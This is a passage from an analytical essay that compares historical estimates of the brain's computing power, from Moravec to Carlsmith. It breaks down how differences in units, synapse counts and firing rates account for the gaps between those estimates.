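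Dobek and colleagues don't give FLOP counts, and the number of parameters is a poor substitute because a convolutional network uses each filter at many positions. But the size of the first layer can be worked out from the parameter counts. Shortening the film from 40 steps to 20 removes 36,000 parameters, which is exactly 8 filters × 15 × 15 pixels × 20 steps. The rebuilt network therefore has the same first layer as the one Baccus described, and should also need about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s. Using 20 steps cuts that by almost half and lowers the correlation by 0.04 to 0.09.

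The same change removes only 2,880 parameters from the smaller networks, which is consistent with 16 filters of 3 × 3 pixels. If a smaller network applies these filters at every pixel, its first layer takes about 3 × 10^7 FLOP per step, less than a sixth of the convolutional network's.

*Inferring hidden structure in multilayered neural circuits* (Maheswaranathan, Kastner and colleagues, 2018) describes an older, even smaller model, with two layers of filters and thresholds and only thousands of parameters. It predicted ganglion cells' impulses 53% better than a single filter did, though for random flicker rather than natural scenes. If a model of one cell has 2,000 to 10,000 parameters and uses each for one multiplication and one addition per update, 100 updates per second take 4 × 10^5 to 2 × 10^6 FLOP/s. A million cells would then need 4 × 10^11 to 2 × 10^12 FLOP/s.

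Making each unit more capable is another way to improve predictions. *Higher-Order Convolution Improves Neural Predictivity in the Retina* (2025) did this by changing the convolution. Baccus likewise expected he could simplify his network by adding some of the nonlinear behaviour of real cells.

### More work or less economy?

FLOP counts for the retina have risen partly because newer models cover more of the retina's functions, and partly because researchers built them to be accurate rather than to minimize computation. At 100 updates per second, going from one filter per ganglion cell to one unit for every cell in the circuit multiplies the FLOP count by 11. Switching from that model to the convolutional network multiplies it by another 40.

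Little of that factor of 40 seems to come from the retina's complexity. When 2,500 ganglion cells share the network, it has about six internal units per ganglion cell, while the retina has about ten cells. The network needs more computation because every unit in its first layer has 9,000 inputs (225 pixels at 40 different times). At each step it multiplies all of them, including those from the 39 images it has already processed.

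A more efficient program could apply each filter's spatial pattern once to the newest image, store the result, and then combine the last 40 results. This takes about 530 FLOP per unit instead of 18,000. The output is exact only if the filter's spatial pattern changes in strength alone over time, so this method might lose some accuracy. With this change alone, the network would need about 1.7 × 10^12 FLOP/s for the whole retina, a fifth of the original figure.

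The factor of 11 better indicates how much computation the retina's additional functions need, though the split isn't exact. The convolutional network reproduces responses that nobody has shown the less demanding design can match, and no one has built either model for a complete human retina. Still, the one-unit-per-cell design, the 2018 model and the more efficient convolutional network all need between 2 × 10^11 and 2 × 10^12 FLOP/s. That is 200 to 2,000 times Moravec's number of instructions per second, with a factor of ten due to updating 100 times per second instead of 10. With his scaling factor of 100,000, the brain would need 2 × 10^16 to 2 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

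## How much of the disagreement came from the unit?

Measured in orders of magnitude, at most about half of the gap between the lowest and highest synapse-based estimates came from the unit. Carlsmith puts these estimates between 10^12 and 10^17 operations per second. The lowest is from 1996, by Robert Freitas, who writes on medical nanotechnology, and the highest is Bostrom's upper figure. Before rounding, they differ by a factor of 160,000. Different numbers for neurons, synapses and firing rates explain a factor of 500, and different ways of counting operations explain the remaining factor of 320.

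Some authors disagreed about the brain but still reached the same total. Others used the same unit and got totals that differed by a factor of 100.

### The estimates in one table

Most early estimates multiply three numbers: how many parts of some kind the brain has, how many times per second each one acts, and how many operations each action is worth. People often chose the last number casually. In the mailing-list post *UPLOAD*, Leitl (1997) allowed 100 operations per synapse per millisecond and described them as "vanilla computer ops, not important". In another post, *Brain on the Back of an Envelope*, Witham (1997) gave each synapse 100 calculations per second, "not necessarily floating point".

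| Estimate | What the author counted | How many | Times per second | Operations each time | Result per second, original unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | Edge and motion detections | 10^10 | 10 | 100 | 10^13 instructions |
| Moravec, 1998 | Edge and motion detections | 10^11 | 10 | 100 | 10^14 instructions |
| Merkle, 1989, retina | Centre-surround computations | 10^8 to 10^10 | 100 | 100 | 10^12 to 10^14 analog adds |
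| Merkle, 1989, synapses | Impulses at synapses | 10^15 | 10 | 1 | 10^16 synapse operations |
| Freitas, 1996 | Impulses at synapses | 10^13 | 10 | 1/64 | 10^14 bits, or 1.6 × 10^12 FLOP |
| Leitl, 1997 | Updates of synapses | 10^15 | 1,000 | 100 | 10^20 "ops" |
| Witham, 1997 | Calculations at synapses | 10^13 | 100 in all | (included) | 10^15 "ops" |
| Bostrom, 1998 | Bits arriving at synapses | 5 × 10^14 | 100 | 5 | 2.5 × 10^17, given as 10^17 "ops" |
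| Sandberg, 1998 | Impulses between cortical columns | 10^14 | 100 | 1 | 10^16 instructions |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | Updates of connections | 10^14 | 200 | 1 | 2 × 10^16 calculations |
| Dix, 2005 | Synaptic operations | 10^14 | 100 | 1 | 10^16 synaptic operations |
| Kurzweil, 2005, copying a person | Impulses at synapses | 10^14 | 200 | 1,000 | 2 × 10^19, given as 10^19 calculations |

For the retina estimates, the "how many" column shows the retina's million outputs multiplied by the author's scaling factor. Merkle's energy estimate doesn't fit the table, because he divided the brain's power by the energy of one event.

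Excluding the retina estimates, the number of synapses or links and the rate each vary by a factor of 100. The number of operations per event varies by a factor of 64,000, but not all of that comes from the unit. Freitas's 1/64 and Bostrom's 5 are rules for converting signals into operations. Leitl's 100 and Kurzweil's 1,000 are guesses about how much work a program must do to imitate a synapse or a dendrite, and people could still dispute those guesses if everyone used the same unit.

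The rates also measure different things. Merkle's 10 per second is an average firing rate. Leitl's 1,000 is how often a program updates each synapse, once per millisecond of simulated time. Bostrom introduced his 100 as the average frequency of signals, but in a note he equated it with a time step of 10 milliseconds and wrote that a 1-millisecond step would add an order of magnitude. Witham's 100 calculations per second could mean 100 updates of one calculation each, or one impulse per second that takes 100 calculations to process.

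This means we can only partly break down the gap between the two mailing-list estimates. Leitl's total is 100,000 times Witham's. A factor of 100 comes from the number of synapses, but we can't tell how much of the remaining factor of 1,000 comes from the rate of synaptic events and how much from the computation assumed for each event.

Leitl's conclusion also depended on the kind of operation he counted. He rated a PC by the number of words it could fetch from memory, 10^8 per second, and concluded that a brain was equivalent to 10^12 PCs. With Witham's rating of 10^9 operations per second for a workstation, Leitl's estimate would make the brain equivalent to 10^11 workstations.

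### From Freitas to Kurzweil to Bostrom

Freitas, whom Carlsmith quotes in full, assumed 10^10 neurons with 1,000 synapses each, firing 10 times per second. That makes 10^14 synaptic impulses per second, and he counted each impulse as one bit. He then divided by 64, because the largest supercomputers used 64-bit words, and got "about one teraflop".

The gaps between his estimate and two of the others split like this:

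| Source of the difference | Freitas to Kurzweil (1999) | Kurzweil (1999) to Bostrom | Freitas to Bostrom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of neurons | × 10 | × 1 | × 10 |
| Synapses per neuron | × 1 | × 5 | × 5 |
| Rate | × 20 | × 0.5 | × 10 |
| Unit | × 64 | × 5 | × 320 |
| Total | × 12,800 | × 12.5 | × 160,000 |

The unit is the largest single factor in the difference between Freitas's and Kurzweil's estimates, although neurons and rate together make a bigger difference, a factor of 200. Between Kurzweil and Bostrom, the unit matters more than the assumptions about the brain. Bostrom assumed five times as many synapses but half the rate, which gives 2.5 times as many signals. Counting the bits in each signal raises his total by a further factor of five. He then rounded that total down by a factor of 2.5, which happens to cancel the difference in the number of signals.

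Freitas's division by 64 is reasonable for measuring data, because a computer can pack 64 yes-or-no signals into one 64-bit word to store or send them. But each impulse arrives at a different synapse, and to process it, the program has to add that synapse's weight to the right neuron's total. This takes one floating-point addition for each impulse rather than one for every 64, so the brain Freitas describes needs 10^14 FLOP/s.

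The division also makes the answer depend on the design of supercomputers. If Freitas had used 8-bit words, which Carlsmith guesses would be precise enough, he would have got 1.25 × 10^13 for the same brain.

Freitas (1999), in *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, similarly rates the desktop computers of 1998 at 10^9 to 10^10 bits per second, or about 10^8 operations per second. His 1996 estimate for the brain equals 10,000 to 100,000 of these desktops if we compare bits per second, or a million if we count each impulse as one operation.

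In the same chapter, he counts a nerve impulse as one bit and each letter of DNA that a cell copies as two bits. This lets him compare nerves, enzymes and computers by data per second, but it doesn't show how much processing each bit needs.

Estimates that all count bits can still differ widely. Freitas assigned one bit to each impulse, and Bostrom assigned "say, 5 bits". A 2012 estimate by Martins and colleagues, which Carlsmith summarises, has 4.3 × 10^15 impulses and 5.5 × 10^16 bits per second, or about 13 bits per impulse. In 1958 the mathematician John von Neumann allowed 14 bits per second for each of 10^10 neurons, or 1.4 × 10^11 bits per second in total. Freitas assumed the same number of neurons, but von Neumann's total is about 700 times smaller because he counted each signal once per neuron, while Freitas counted it at each of a thousand synapses.

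Bostrom's factor of five is therefore hard to classify. It is a difference of unit from Kurzweil, who did not count bits, but Freitas did count them, so there the difference is in how much information each believed an impulse carries. If we classify the factor as a belief about the brain, the unit explains only a factor of 64 in the 160,000-fold gap, or about a third of the gap in orders of magnitude.

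### The same total from different brains

Merkle's 10^16 synapse operations and Kurzweil's 2 × 10^16 calculations are close because two differences in their assumptions almost cancel, so they don't independently confirm each other. Merkle assumed ten times as many synapses as Kurzweil, but Kurzweil assumed a rate twenty times as high. If both had assumed one impulse per second, Merkle would have got 10^15 and Kurzweil 10^14.

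Merkle and Kurzweil's disagreement about the number of synapses matters for memory, which doesn't depend on how often the synapses are active. At one byte per synapse, Merkle's count implies 10^15 bytes and Kurzweil's implies 10^14, a tenfold difference even though their speed estimates are close.

Two more authors reached 10^16 from different assumptions. Alan Dix assumed a tenth as many neurons as Kurzweil, ten times as many synapses on each, and half the rate. The engineer Carver Mead wrote in 1990 that the brain has 10^16 synapses, each receiving about ten impulses per second, and put the total at 10^16 "complex operations". Mead's numbers multiply to 10^17, and Carlsmith noticed that something in the estimate was wrong.

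Four authors agreed to within a factor of two, although their synapse counts ranged from 10^14 to 10^16. All four used firing rates of 10 to 200 per second, well above the 0.1 to 1 that Carlsmith considers likely, and a shared error wouldn't make their estimates differ. Carlsmith adds that estimates of this type are either all useful or all useless. If multiplying synapses by firing rates is the wrong approach, four such estimates are no better than one.

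### A hundredfold gap within MIPS

In the commentary by Hanson and others, Sandberg's 1998 estimate from cortical columns was 10^10 MIPS, a hundred times Moravec's 10^8. Both counted instructions, so their estimates can be compared without converting units.

Part of Sandberg's arithmetic is very sensitive to rounding. He divided 30 billion cortical cells into columns of about 100, which gives 300 million columns, but rounded this to 100 million. Because he linked each column to 1% of the others, the number of links grows with the square of the number of columns. Without the rounding, there would be 9 × 10^14 links instead of 10^14, and his total would be 900 times Moravec's.

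The rounded number of links is more plausible. It gives each column a million links, or 10,000 for each of its hundred neurons, which is the top of Carlsmith's range for synapses per neuron. The unrounded number gives 30,000 links per neuron.

The rate of 100 impulses per second is reasonable for a whole column, but not for each of its links. If each link is one synapse, it carries only one neuron's impulses, about one per second. Sandberg's calculation counts every impulse on all of the column's million links. Counting each impulse only on its own neuron's 10,000 links gives 10^14 impulses per second in total. At one instruction per impulse, that is 10^8 MIPS, the same as Moravec's figure.

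Sandberg may not have meant to count individual impulses, however. He said the estimate drew on what people had learned from neural simulations, and he treated each column as a single unit of thought. In a program built that way, each unit sends its output to every unit it connects to, and the programmer chooses the rate of 100 updates per second. The figure of 10^10 MIPS is then a reasonable estimate of the computing power needed for one particular program, but it is about a hundred times too high as a count of what happens in the brain.

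Sandberg and Moravec also meant slightly different things by an instruction. Sandberg thought one instruction per impulse "not unreasonable on dedicated hardware". Moravec had in mind general-purpose computers, which need about four instructions to process a weighted input. At that rate, running Sandberg's network on an ordinary processor would take 4 × 10^10 MIPS, 400 times Moravec's figure.

### Is the unit negligible at this precision?

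Sandberg suggested that the choice of unit hardly matters when he accepted MIPS, despite its faults, for order-of-magnitude estimates. Ten years later, Sandberg and Bostrom wrote that exact numbers weren't necessary for the computing power needed to emulate a brain, because a tenfold increase in the requirement would delay emulation by only about five years.

Carlsmith makes a related claim about the synapse counts, attributing most of their variation to the number of synapses and the average firing rate.

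We can test this by making one assumption the same for every estimate at a time. The third column below counts one operation per event and keeps each author's beliefs about the brain. The fourth keeps each author's operations per event but uses 10^14 impulses per second at synapses for every estimate, which is the middle of Carlsmith's range.

| Estimate | Operations per second, as calculated | Same unit | Same brain |
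|---|---|---|---|
| Freitas, 1996 | 1.6 × 10^12 | 10^14 | 1.6 × 10^12 |
| Merkle, 1989, synapses | 10^16 | 10^16 | 10^14 |
| Dix, 2005 | 10^16 | 10^16 | 10^14 |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 2 × 10^16 | 2 × 10^16 | 10^14 |
| Bostrom, 1998 | 2.5 × 10^17 | 5 × 10^16 | 5 × 10^14 |
| Highest divided by lowest | 160,000 | 500 | 320 |

Carlsmith is right about the middle of the range, where Merkle, Dix and Kurzweil all counted one operation per event, so the unit explains none of the differences between their estimates. Uncertainty about the brain can produce a wide range even within a single unit. Malickas's estimate, also in Sandberg and Bostrom's table, runs from 10^15 to 10^18 synaptic operations per second because Malickas allowed 100 to 10,000 synapses per neuron and 100 to 1,000 impulses per second.

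At the ends of the range, the choice of unit affects the estimate about as much as assumptions about the brain do. Freitas's estimate is the clearest example. His count of 10^14 impulses per second is the only one of the five event counts within Carlsmith's range of 10^13 to 10^15, and the other four are at least ten times the top of that range. Yet his published estimate is the lowest by far, because he divided his count by 64.

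Such factors mattered to Bostrom, who was trying to forecast when supercomputers would match the brain. He assumed that computers double in speed every 12 to 18 months. At that rate, a 320-fold increase takes 8 to 12 years and a 500-fold increase takes 9 to 13, both longer than the four-year range he gave for reaching 10^14.

Sandberg's remark also applied only to MIPS ratings, not to units in general. The hundredfold spread between MIPS and FLOP/s and Freitas's factor of 64 are both too large to ignore, even in an order-of-magnitude estimate.

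### What a shared unit can hide

The opposite view is that putting every estimate in one unit hides a more important difference. Some authors counted events in the brain, and others estimated what a computer would need to match the brain's performance.

Kurzweil's estimates of 1999 and 2005 support this view. He used the same synapse numbers and firing rates for both his count of connection updates and his figure for copying a person, so they can't explain the thousandfold gap between the two.

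In 2010, Rahul Sarpeshkar estimated the brain's computing power in both synaptic operations and FLOP. According to Carlsmith, he counted 240 trillion synapses at 5 impulses per second, which is 1.2 × 10^15 synaptic operations per second. His lower bound for the computing required, including learning and each neuron's decision whether to fire, was 6 × 10^16 FLOP/s. The second number is 50 times the first, but they don't conflict, because Sarpeshkar thinks each synaptic operation takes many FLOP to reproduce.

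Carlsmith finds four different things that people might mean by the FLOP/s "equivalent" to a brain. The early authors did not use these categories, but their figures fit them roughly as follows:

| Meaning of "equivalent" | Early figure that fits | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Enough to do the brain's tasks by any method | Moravec's 10^14 | Studying a brain shows what is enough, not the minimum |
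| Enough to do them in a brain-like way | Kurzweil's 10^19 | Any standard for how brain-like is likely to be arbitrary |
| Enough for a system that people could find by training or engineering | Bostrom's 10^17 | It depends on what researchers are able to discover |
| A rating like the ones people give computers | Merkle's 10^16 | It tends to turn into one of the two task-based meanings above |

Some of these matches are uncertain. Carlsmith finds it unclear what Moravec and Kurzweil had in mind, though he sees some evidence that they meant performing tasks by any method. Merkle's match is clearer, because he began by asking how many operations the brain performs, just as people ask how many MIPS an IBM PC performs. Kurzweil's 10^19 is for preserving a particular person, and Carlsmith explicitly leaves personal identity out of his definition of task performance.

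Bostrom gave a good reason why both figures could be right. Moravec's 10^14 depends on efficient shortcuts that programmers might not be able to work out until they had built a whole brain neuron by neuron. Bostrom thought that could take up to 10^17 operations per second. In that case, the first machine to match a person would need the higher speed, but later ones could run at the lower one.

Moravec saw little use in counting events at all. In his reply to Sandberg, in the commentary by Hanson and others, he added that the brain has to work with huge numbers of very slow parts, so a signal can pass through only a few of them in the time available. A robot with a fast processor can take many steps in sequence, which Moravec thought allowed designs much better suited to robots than neural networks are. If he was right, the brain produces many of its impulses because its parts are slow, and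 a computer would not need to reproduce them.

This objection explains why no conversion rate can settle the argument between Moravec and Sandberg. Even an exact table of instructions per FLOP would not show whether a program has to handle every impulse. But the objection doesn't prove that efficient programming caused the hundredfold gap between their estimates, because the wiring of the columns shows that an overcount of impulses is enough to produce it.

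Bostrom explained the gap between his 10^17 and Moravec's 10^14 by redundancy. He argued that large groups of neurons often have to fire together to keep noise from drowning out the signal, so a program could do the work of the whole group at once. He saw no reason to think that the retina is more redundant than the cortex, and suspected it is less redundant. If he was right, scaling up from the retina would make Moravec's figure too high.

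Most of that gap disappears without assuming any redundancy. Before rounding, Bostrom's figure is 2,500 times Moravec's. Counting impulses instead of bits divides the ratio by 5, and using one impulse per second instead of 100 divides it by another 100, which leaves a factor of 5. At 0.1 impulses per second, Bostrom's count is half of Moravec's figure. If the 100 per second referred to a program's time steps rather than a firing rate, the same reduction is still possible, but it comes from a program that skips inactive synapses.

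A gap that looks like a difference between two kinds of estimate can therefore come from inaccurate numbers for the brain, but correcting those numbers doesn't show that both kinds measure the same thing. Bostrom's corrected count is close to Moravec's figure only if handling an impulse takes one instruction. If it takes 50 operations, as Sarpeshkar's numbers imply, the gap at one impulse per second is again 250-fold.
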